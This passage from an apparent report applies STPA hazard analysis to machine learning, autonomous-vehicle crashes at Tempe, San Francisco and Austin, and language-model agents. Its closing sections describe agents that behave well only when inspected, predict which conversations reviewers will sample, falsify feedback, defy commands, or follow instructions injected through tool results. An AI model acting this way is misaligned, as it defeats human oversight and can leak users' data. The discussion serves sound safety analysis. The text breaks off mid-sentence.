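In terms of Ashby's conditions for control, developers have goals, means of changing the detector, and tests to observe it, but only a rough model of how it will respond. An engineer who opens a water valve further knows roughly how much the flow will increase, whereas a developer who adds 1,000 night images can expect better detection at night but can't be sure what else will change. Developers therefore depend heavily on test results.

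Small tests give them limited information. Suppose a detector misses children in 5% of night scenes, and the test includes only 30 such scenes. The chance that it passes without a miss is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

Now suppose the developers train ten versions, all with the same 5% miss rate, and release any version that passes. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is

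$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^{10} \approx 0.91$$

Versions of the same detector probably tend to miss the same children, which would lower this figure. But the example shows how developers can weaken their feedback by repeating a test until they get the result they want. They can reduce the problem by reserving some scenes for a single final test.

Reports from cars in use could make up for a small test, but when a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no detection to report. Engineers therefore have to design another source of feedback. For instance, the car could save its images whenever the driver brakes hard and the detector has found nothing.

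### The survey of 31 papers

Analysts had rarely drawn a development loop for learned systems when Qi and colleagues published their survey in 2023. For the survey, Qi's team searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. Removing those that mentioned STPA only in passing left 59, and then removing duplicates and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning left 31.

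They classified all 31 papers as modelling operation, and only two as also modelling development. Those two, from 2018 and 2020, dealt with the safety and security of automated vehicles. Seventeen of the 31 papers modified STPA, mostly by combining it with another method, such as fault tree analysis or a security analysis. The other 14 used it unchanged.

The search terms on robotics and autonomous systems may have brought in papers on systems where learning played only a small part. The 31 papers include studies of automatic cranes and a smart television. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that STPA analysts concentrated on operation than that they tried to model training and found it impossible.

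### DeepSTPA and the braking policy

Qi and colleagues developed DeepSTPA to fill two gaps they saw in these papers. The method divides the network into layers and adds control loops for four stages of development: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. An analyst can use these loops to trace a hazard found in operation back to an earlier decision by the developers.

The published example is the braking policy that Chae and colleagues trained. Since reinforcement learning uses experience from a simulator, the data stage becomes "environment preparation", in which developers design the reward and the simulated scenarios. During training they choose the network's structure, decide how often the policy should try new actions, and set up a replay buffer, which stores past experience for reuse. They then test the policy and install it in the car.

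Qi and colleagues give five examples of unsafe control actions, but not all of them are control actions in the handbook's sense:

| Example | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Incomplete reward function design | A decision by the developers |
| Wrong hyperparameter setting | A decision by the developers |
| The braking component does not provide the correct signal | An unsafe control action in operation |
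| The kernel size or stride in a convolutional layer is too large | A property of the network's design |
| The estimated Q value differs from the true maximum | A possible cause of an unsafe command |

A convolutional layer processes an image through a small moving window, where the kernel size is the size of the window and the stride is how far it moves at each step. Both are fixed while the car is driving, so they are not commands in the operating loop. They fit better as choices in the development loop, such as "The developers choose a stride of 16 pixels when distant pedestrians are only 10 pixels wide." It is also unclear why an analysis of this policy includes a convolutional layer, because the policy receives positions and speeds rather than images.

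The Q value is the network's estimate of the total future reward for an action. If the estimate is wrong, the policy may choose a bad action, so the error can help explain an unsafe command. Analysts using standard STPA would look for such errors in the fourth step.

The examples from development also leave out the context. "Wrong hyperparameter setting" does not specify which setting is wrong or when it would be dangerous. Developers would know what to check if the example were "The developers set the discount factor to 0.9 when braking has to begin three seconds before a collision."

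Qi and colleagues suggest causes for the wrong Q value, such as poor generalisation and rewards that are too infrequent. Their remedies include more varied training data, a better balance between new and familiar actions, a replay buffer and extra rewards. These are common reinforcement learning techniques, and the control diagram already includes a replay buffer. Extra rewards could also favour the wrong behaviour, so they would need the same check as the original reward.

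### How strong the comparison with ordinary STPA is

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for learned systems. They rate DeepSTPA's coverage of hazards and causes as "comprehensive" and STPA's as "partial", but they also rate DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty as high and STPA's as low. They based these ratings on their own qualitative judgement and didn't compare how many faults each method revealed.

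They also write that the original STPA cannot identify the developers' unsafe control actions unless an analyst models the machine-learning lifecycle. The same is true of any controller an analyst leaves out of the diagram. Nothing in STPA prevents analysts from including the developers, so this is not a limit of the method itself.

DeepSTPA's lifecycle loops are nevertheless useful because they remind analysts to include decisions about rewards, scenarios and tests. The case for modelling layers is weaker because neither layer example is a convincing control action, and developers could find both problems by reviewing the network's design and testing its estimates.

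### Other applications to machine learning

Several other groups have used STPA to examine how people develop and change learned systems. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) analysed face recognition for police investigations and a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that generates images for artists. *From Silos to Systems* covered a sepsis warning for premature babies, an insulin controller trained by reinforcement learning, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) examined an application that recommends walking trails.

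| Study | What the analysts reported | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Jatho and colleagues | 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions for face recognition | They compared a finding about the drug score with earlier research |
| *Beyond the ML Model* | 38 unsafe control actions in two stages of development | They compared the results with FMEA and published problems |
| *From Silos to Systems* | Nine control diagrams and several recurring kinds of flaw | They consulted experts and published research |
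| Hong and colleagues | 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 | They reported no check against recorded failures |

The totals are not comparable, because the analysts counted different things and chose different levels of detail. None of the groups predicted failures from a system's documents before release and then compared those predictions with the failures that followed.

The drug score comes closest to a check against a real problem. It is meant to prevent addiction and overdoses, but its developers trained it to predict the misuse and illegal distribution of prescription drugs. Doctors may refuse to treat patients with high scores, and some of those patients may turn to more dangerous illegal drugs. A score that reduces prescription misuse could therefore increase deaths. In the development loop, the developers gave the training procedure the wrong objective.

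Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that others had already identified this mismatch. They write that the first steps of STPA revealed it, whereas finding it originally took substantial research. However, they drew on earlier research about such scores, so hindsight may have helped them. They also had no access to the real scoring system or its data.

In their analysis, they replaced the "wrong duration" type of unsafe control action with "too much or too little", which suits decisions that have a size rather than a length. For example, if developers are too strict in choosing photographs for a face database, they may leave out the actual offender. If they are not strict enough, they may let in altered or mislabelled photographs. The handbook already treats commands that are too strong or too weak as part of the "given" type, so the change gives analysts a better prompt but doesn't add coverage.

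*Beyond the ML Model* offers the most direct comparison between methods, because the same researchers applied STPA and FMEA to the same system:

| Stage | Unsafe control actions from STPA | Failure modes from FMEA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with its safety filters | 16 | 14 |

Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words, which could make the system less useful to the social groups that coined them. STPA also revealed problems between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements sends them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. The FMEA of data preparation covered six filtering steps, none of which included that exchange.

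The similar totals do not show that the methods are equally thorough, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units. The same lead author carried out both analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. The difference in the kinds of problem they found is more informative, and suggests that STPA is useful for development partly because analysts have to include the people who give and receive instructions in their diagram.

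*From Silos to Systems* also describes problems between teams. Model developers often use a dataset that another group prepared for its own purposes, with no feedback between the two groups. If the model developers find that hidden pedestrians have no labels, for example, they may have no way to get the dataset corrected. An analyst can see this missing feedback only by drawing the data team separately from the model developers.

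Rismani, Dobbe and Moon propose one new class of loss scenario, for capabilities that change through retraining, updates or wider use faster than people adapt the safeguards. They consider this class unique to AI, but it does not fill a gap in the taxonomy, because Leveson's 2004 outline already covered processes that change while their controls do not. The class is still a useful prompt, since learned systems may change in this way more often.

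Hong and colleagues treat a change to the trail application's language model or prompts as a control action by its data scientists. The action is unsafe if the data scientists upgrade the model without checking how the new version works with the rest of the application. This is an example of a development loop that continues after release.

Hong and colleagues used a language model to suggest many of the losses and hazards. It generated hazards for all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but they report that the analysis quickly became hard to manage. People still had to decide which hazards mattered, and the team designed controls for only three of the 50 merged hazards.

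### Causes of AI error in ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry has its own framework for tracing errors to data and training. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two existing standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a processor fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault because a function is not good enough for its purpose. The safety company UL explains that such a "functional insufficiency" can be a performance limit or a gap in the function's specification. ISO/PAS 8800 uses a chain of cause and effect to trace these insufficiencies to their root causes. According to the software company Model Engineering Solutions,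 root causes include gaps in the data and limitations of the model.

Like STAMP, ISO/PAS 8800 covers accidents that happen without a malfunction. The two differ mainly in how analysts organise the causes. In ISO/PAS 8800, they trace a chain back from an unsafe output to its root cause, while in STPA they look for places in a control loop where a correct input leads to a wrong output. For the detector that misses pedestrians at night, an engineer using ISO/PAS 8800 could record a gap in the data. An analyst using the development loop would also ask why the test results did not reveal the gap and why the developers released that version.

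ISO/PAS 8800 probably gives better prompts about data than STPA does. It sets out a life cycle for datasets that covers safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Missing night scenes could be a flaw in the requirements or the design, and careless labelling would fit best under implementation. A dataset that contains no electric scooters because developers collected it years ago would be a maintenance problem. STPA's general category of inadequate feedback does not distinguish these cases.

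The specification is less obviously suited to addressing a poor reward. Its detailed guidance on deriving safety requirements concerns supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, whereas a braking policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from a reward instead. Engineers could use the dataset life cycle for the pedestrian detector and draw a development loop for both the detector and the policy. Each stage of the life cycle would then be a separate command for someone to give and check.

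## Road accidents put through the taxonomy

The three cases below are a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a serious injury in San Francisco in 2023, and a series of incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses. As with the emergency braking car, the controller's boundary comes after the first signal that someone can check against the scene.

### The death in Tempe

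On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for taking over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a detailed record of what the system concluded about the woman while the car approached at about 70 km/h:

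| Seconds before impact | Object class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
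| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Four controllers gave unsafe control actions or failed to give safe ones:

- **UCA-U1:** The driving system does not brake when a pedestrian is crossing into its path.
- **UCA-U2:** The operator does not brake when the driving system has failed to respond to a pedestrian.
- **UCA-U3:** Uber tests the car on public roads when it cannot rely on either the driving system or the operator to brake in an emergency.
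- **UCA-U4:** Arizona allows the tests when it has not checked how Uber manages the risk of a crash.

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to travel along the lane. The system assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the woman was walking across the road.

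Misclassifying her was a feedback flaw and discarding her earlier positions was a process model flaw, so the remedies differ. A better classifier might have identified her correctly, but a system that kept her earlier positions could have detected her sideways movement even if it misclassified her as a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

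Another process model flaw was that the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were at a crosswalk. It could still use a person's velocity to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

### The delay before braking

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system would then brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

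These rules are control algorithm flaws, but removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software let deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If braking had begun at once, and ignoring the slight slowing already under way, the speed after $t$ seconds would have been

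$$v(t) = 19.3 - 2.5\,t^2$$

The car would have covered the 22 metres in about 1.24 seconds and hit her at 15.5 metres per second, or 56 km/h. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³. With that setting and the original maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. To avoid her altogether, the car needed an earlier and better prediction of her path.

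Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path and avoided her. Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation does not show which change was decisive.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to decide between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

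### The operator, Uber and Arizona

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully no later than 2.1 seconds before impact, which was 3.5 seconds after the system's first detection.

The operator's distraction fits two scenario classes. One analyst could classify it as a feedback problem, because she was not looking at the road and the feedback never reached her. Another could classify it as a flaw in the controller, because the pedestrian was plainly visible and she ignored the available information.

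Uber's managers had a similar problem. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely watched the videos. They had some warning, because between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and retrained nine and dismissed nine. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. An analyst using STPA would put less weight on choosing a main cause. Uber's software relied on an alert operator in the situation where it would not brake by itself, and people are poor at watching for rare failures in automation.

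### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and examined the safety lessons, which were outside the scope of both reports. The unsafe control actions are:

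- **UCA-C1:** The car accelerates when a pedestrian is crossing its lane ahead.
- **UCA-C2:** The car brakes too late when a pedestrian has landed in its lane.
- **UCA-C3:** The car drives forward when a pedestrian is trapped underneath it.
- **UCA-C4:** Cruise runs the car without a safety driver when the driving system is still under development.

For UCA-C1, Koopman reports that a machine-learned component predicted the pedestrian would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. She did leave the car's lane, as predicted, so the flaw is in the control algorithm. Its rule let the car keep accelerating, which is doubtful because California law requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or otherwise protect them.

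About 4.8 seconds before the car hit the woman, it also had evidence of the first collision, because its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. But Exponent found that the system did not consider this when it planned its own path. The flaw could be an incomplete process model that did not represent collisions between other road users, or a control algorithm that failed to combine two correct predictions.

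The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car lost track of her 2 seconds before hitting her and recognised her only intermittently afterwards. Koopman calls this "forgetting" a pedestrian who had just been hit nearby. The lost track could be a feedback flaw, if the detector missed her, or a process model flaw, if the software discarded her when it should have predicted that she would still be nearby.

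Koopman's view that the car had time to stop before hitting her seems right. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed in the lane, would have been early enough. A car that responded when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds more. Exponent nevertheless concluded that a collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to that first impact, and it argues that a human driver would probably have reacted too slowly. The car actually sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at about 30 km/h.

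### Why the car moved again

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the car wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car was programmed to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane and stopping there. In this case, it should have made an emergency stop. The misclassification was a process model flaw, caused partly by the car's inaccurate tracking of the woman at the moment of impact. Koopman adds that the car's own body largely hid her from its LiDAR.

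The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane edge, so the system treated its position as unacceptable and drove on. An analyst could treat the map as part of the controller's stored model of the road, which puts the error in the process model, or as information supplied to the controller, which puts it under feedback and other information.

The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that it should have waited for remote staff to approve any further movement. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also mentions that keeping a safety driver in the car, a more cautious choice, could have prevented the dragging.

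A camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Better recognition of pedestrians in general might not have helped, because Exponent found that the car responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the object were a pedestrian. The system needed to locate her. The car eventually stopped because her legs made a wheel slip, which the system treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

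Another feedback flaw followed the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff meant to show regulators a full video instead of describing the dragging, but internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. This flaw affected the regulators' control of Cruise but did not cause the injury, so it is not in the table below.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Good Morning America reported that officials in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such incidents since the school year began in August. Nobody was injured.

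Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes how cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus drove on too soon:

1. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.
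3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. It then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The third step is a process model flaw and the fourth is a control algorithm flaw. The rule in the first step already existed, but this behaviour appeared only after the predictions changed. Waymo still fixed the rule, so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. This repair is sensible because it protects against any future prediction with the same error.

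The incidents continued after the fix. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain the answer or give a probable cause.

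There are two unsafe control actions:

- **UCA-W1:** The car moves off when a stopped school bus still has its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
- **UCA-W2:** The remote assistant tells the car that a school bus has no active signals when it does.

Even UCA-W1 could be classified as either of two types. An analyst could say that the car gives a command to move when it should not, or that it ends its stop too soon, which is a wrong duration. The remote assistant's answer also fits two categories. It supplied a fact, as a sensor reading would, but it also released the car to continue, as an instruction from another controller would.

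The classification of two later Waymo recalls depends heavily on the wording of the filings. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detects a flooded lane but may slow down without stopping, so the feedback is correct and the flaw is in the controller. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes cars driving at speed into motorway construction zones to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so the flaw could be in the control algorithm, in perception, or in both.

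### The causes classified

The table covers the causes and contributing factors in the three main cases. "Controller" means the controller behaviour class, and "execution" means control execution. For decisions by companies, managers and regulators, the controller is whoever made the decision.

| Case | Cause | Scenario class | Flaw category | Fit | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian | Feedback | Inadequate feedback | One | Probably learned |
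| Uber | The software discarded her earlier positions | Controller | Process model | One | Ordinary software |
| Uber | The software did not expect crossings away from crosswalks | Controller | Process model | One | Ordinary software |
| Uber | The software suppressed braking for a second | Controller | Control algorithm | One | Ordinary software |
| Uber | The software did not brake hard just to soften an impact | Controller | Control algorithm | One | Ordinary software |
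| Uber | Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Controller or execution | Control algorithm or control path | Two | Organisation |
| Uber | The operator was watching her phone | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or process model | Two | Person |
| Uber | Uber removed the second operator | Controller | Control algorithm | One | Organisation |
| Uber | Managers rarely watched the videos | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or process model | Two | Organisation |
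| Uber | Uber had an inadequate safety culture | None | None | None | Organisation |
| Uber | Arizona had no safety-focused approval process | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or control algorithm | Two | Organisation |
| Uber | The woman crossed in front of the car | None | None | None | Outside event |
| Cruise | The car accelerated because it predicted a clear lane | Controller | Control algorithm | One | Partly learned |
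| Cruise | The car did not consider a collision between the Nissan and the woman | Controller | Process model or control algorithm | Two | Not disclosed |
| Cruise | The car lost track of her | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or process model | Two | Probably learned |
| Cruise | The car's track of her was inaccurate at impact | Feedback | Inadequate feedback | One | Not disclosed |
| Cruise | The car concluded that it had been in a side collision | Controller | Process model | One | Not disclosed |
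| Cruise | The system did not classify or track her legs | Feedback | Inadequate feedback | One | Probably learned |
| Cruise | The map had the wrong label for the lane edge | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or process model | Two | Not disclosed |
| Cruise | The car pulled over without waiting for remote staff | Controller | Control algorithm | One | Ordinary software |
| Cruise | Cruise ran the car without a safety driver | Controller | Control algorithm | One | Organisation |
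| Cruise | The Nissan threw her into the car's lane | None | None | None | Outside event |
| Waymo | The car concluded that it was in the way of a priority vehicle | Controller | Process model | One | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Clearing the way took priority over staying stopped | Controller | Control algorithm | One | Ordinary software |
| Waymo | The remote assistant gave the wrong answer | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or unsafe input from another controller | Two | Person |

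Of the 25 causes, 14 fit one category, eight fit two and three fit none. Two of those three are outside events that the car had to cope with, so they belong in the context of an unsafe control action. The third, "inadequate safety culture", is a label for many separate decisions. For instance, Uber had no manager responsible solely for assessing the risk of its road tests. An analyst would have to break this label down before placing it in a control loop, so the three causes do not reveal a gap in coverage.

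The categories are less well separated. Six of the eight causes that fit two categories lie on the boundary between feedback and controller behaviour, even with a rule for where perception ends. Learned components are not the main reason, though. Of the 15 causes inside the cars' own driving systems, 12 fit a single category, compared with only two of the ten that involve people, organisations or outside events. Analysts seem to find it harder to separate feedback from belief in a distracted operator than in a car whose engineers recorded its data.

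All six causes in ordinary software fit one category, as do three of the four that are learned, partly learned or probably learned. These numbers are too small to show that learning makes a difference. Koopman identifies one component as learned, the Cruise car's path prediction. It correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the lane and that her path would cross the Nissan's, but the car made poor use of both predictions.

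None of the causes belongs only to control execution, and none belongs to process behaviour. The NTSB found no mechanical defect in Uber's car, and Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure in Cruise's. These findings support Leveson's claim that accidents can happen without a component failure. The cases can't be used to estimate how often brakes or wiring fail, because they attracted attention for their automated driving decisions.

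### How far to trust the count

The classifications are one author's judgement, not the investigators'. If perception counted as part of the controller, three causes that now fit only the feedback category would move to controller behaviour. The total also depends on how finely the causes are divided, so the pattern is more informative than the exact numbers.

Limited disclosure makes the origins of the causes uncertain. The NTSB describes what Uber's classifier did but not how Uber built it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2024) criticises the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis. Waymo left the cause section of its school bus filing blank and did not specify in the defect description whether the new prediction method was learned. Five of the 25 causes therefore have no known origin, and "probably learned" is an inference from how developers usually build object recognition.

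Hindsight is a more serious limit, because investigators had already found these causes. An analyst with access to Uber's design could have read the rules for discarding positions and suppressing braking, and Thomas's questions about how a controller updates its process model might have led to the rule for discarding positions. But reading the classifier would not have revealed that it would fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

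Uber knew about one of the hazards, pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to deal with them, and operators told the NTSB that they met such pedestrians routinely. The software still had no goal for them. An analyst who had raised the same hazard would also have needed a way to get the developers to act on it.

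## AI agents built on language models

A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to software tools and let it use them repeatedly. The model writes a request, such as "list tomorrow's events". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. It has one tool for listing events, one for changing an event and one for sending an email.

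### The agent as controller

STPA's control loop fits this agent with little adjustment:

| Part of the loop | In the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Controller | The language model and the software that runs it |
| Orders from other controllers | The developer's standing instructions and the user's requests |
| Control actions | Tool calls, such as moving a meeting |
| Control path | The software and network connections that carry out the calls |
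| Controlled process | The calendar and the user's correspondence |
| Feedback and other information | Tool results, and any facts in the prompts |
| Process model | The context window, and whatever the network learned in training |
| Control algorithm | The trained network |

The context window is the text the model can draw on when it chooses its next step, including the prompts, earlier tool calls and their results. Engineers can read this text, unlike the hidden state of a recurrent network. If the agent moves a meeting into an occupied slot, they can check whether the context listed that slot as free. However, the context doesn't show what the model concluded from it, and the model may have overlooked a line or relied on something from its training.

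Mistakes in an agent's context can also persist. The braking policy discards a pedestrian's position after five time steps, but a tool result in an agent's context can influence all later reasoning, as Doshi and colleagues point out.

In their example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, and every tool works as designed. The unsafe control action is:

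- **UCA-A1:** The agent includes details of an event in an email when they are private.

Thomas's four classes suggest how colleagues could come to see the details:

| Class | Hypothetical scenario |
|---|---|
| Controller behaviour | The calendar marks the appointment as private, but the agent mentions it anyway. |
| Feedback | The calendar does not record which events are private. |
| Control execution | The agent writes only to the user, but the email tool copies in everyone at the meeting. |
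| Process behaviour | The agent sends no email, but the calendar automatically shows colleagues the appointment. |

Engineers could fix the last three without changing the model.

### The agent as controlled process

People and monitoring software control the agent in turn. They write its instructions, grant permissions, block tool calls and can shut it down. The same items therefore have different roles in the two loops:

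| Item | Agent's loop | Supervisors' loop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Controller | Controlled process |
| A new instruction | Order from another controller | Control action |
| A tool call | Control action | Behaviour of the controlled process |
| A transcript of the agent's work | None | Feedback |

This resembles the development loop for a pedestrian detector, except that the supervisors can act while the agent is working.

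The same failure can belong to different classes in different loops. If supervisors forbid the agent to mention medical appointments and it does so anyway, the flaw is controller behaviour in the agent's loop and process behaviour in the supervisors' loop. Analysts can avoid confusion by recording the loop along with the class. The process-behaviour label also suggests a remedy that does not depend on the agent following instructions, such as taking away its email tool.

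### Factors that lead to loss of control

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that leading AI companies do not describe a structured method for finding hazards, and that STPA could reveal causes that less systematic approaches miss.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA's categories to the supervisors' loop. It treats loss of control as a system coming to operate outside its safety constraints. This is much broader than the definition it quotes from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The leaked appointment would meet only the first definition, because the user could still switch the agent off.

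In their control structure, people are the controller and a system containing AI is the controlled process, with an actuator and a sensor between them. They acknowledge that AI can also be a controller, but leave this case out. They also exclude interactions between agents, and cover only the period when the system is in operation. Their main factors are:

| Category | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
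| Control algorithm | Safety constraints are missing or inadequate, or people relax them too soon. People depend too much on the AI to restrict it, or respond too slowly. |
| Process model | People misjudge the AI's goals or abilities, do not realise that it behaves differently during tests, or do not notice distribution shift. |
| Controlled process | The AI ignores commands because it has different goals or priorities, or because it judges a command to be unsafe. |
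| Actuators and sensors | Commands or feedback are late, missing or wrong. The AI may reject a genuine command as coming from an impostor. |

Barrett and colleagues added a column for the AI characteristics behind each factor, such as deception or situational awareness (an AI's knowledge of its own circumstances), but did not need to add a new place to the control loop. The column gives analysts better prompts, because few who read the handbook's description of a process that "responds improperly" would think of one that behaves well only during inspections.

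The taxonomy is weaker at separating flaws into distinct categories. An AI with the wrong goal is listed as a flaw in the controlled process, because the AI does not comply, and as a flaw in the process model, because people thought it had the right goal. Both entries are useful because developers may need to change the AI to fix the first flaw and test it better to fix the second.

The entry for an AI that refuses an unsafe command is harder to justify. The paper's definition does not count a refusal as loss of control if it keeps the system within its safety constraints. In one scenario, an agent that monitors conversations ignores an instruction to flag a common term, because the false alarms would overwhelm staff. The danger increases when people force the agent to comply, so the unsafe control action comes from them.

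That scenario comes from the paper's only demonstration, in which a hypothetical intelligence agency uses an agent to flag planned bomb attacks. Barrett and colleagues report that the framework was straightforward to apply and that many of its entries were relevant. But they wrote both the entries and the example, and did not test the framework on a real system or compare it with another method. They call the list preliminary and leave open whether it would work for far more capable AI.

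### Feedback that the agent can shape

An agent may write the reports that its supervisors rely on, and may know how they check its work. By contrast, the air in a room determines what a thermometer reads but has no control over when the reading is taken or how it is reported.

The *STPA Handbook*'s security question about feedback concerns an adversary, not a controlled process that falsifies its own feedback. An analyst would apply the question to an agent only after deciding to treat the agent as an adversary.

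Barrett and colleagues discuss falsified feedback under the controlled process, list it as a flawed process model in their table, and place it at the sensor in their example. Thomas's classes are clearer here because if an agent misbehaves and the feedback does not show it, the flaw belongs to the feedback class, no matter who caused it.

The usual remedies may not work, though. Suppose the agent that monitors conversations mishandles 5% of them, and reviewers check 100. If they choose at random, the chance that they find no mistakes is

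$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the agent can predict which conversations reviewers will choose and handles those correctly. Reviewers are then certain to find no mistakes, however many conversations they check this way. To find any, they would have to choose conversations unpredictably, after the agent had finished with them.

A better question for analysts is which parts of the feedback the controlled process, here the agent, can change. They can answer it without deciding whether the agent is deceptive. The question also covers false feedback given by mistake, as when an agent misreads an error message and tells its supervisors that an email was sent. Engineers can list every report and log, check which ones the agent can write to, and keep at least one record that it cannot alter.

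### Instructions hidden in tool results

A conventional braking computer may receive a wrong wheel speed reading, but it cannot treat the reading as a pilot's command. A language model receives both instructions and tool results as text in the same context window. An attacker can therefore give an agent instructions by hiding them in a document it will read, a technique called prompt injection. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to publish private data.

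The hidden instruction fits three of the handbook's categories:

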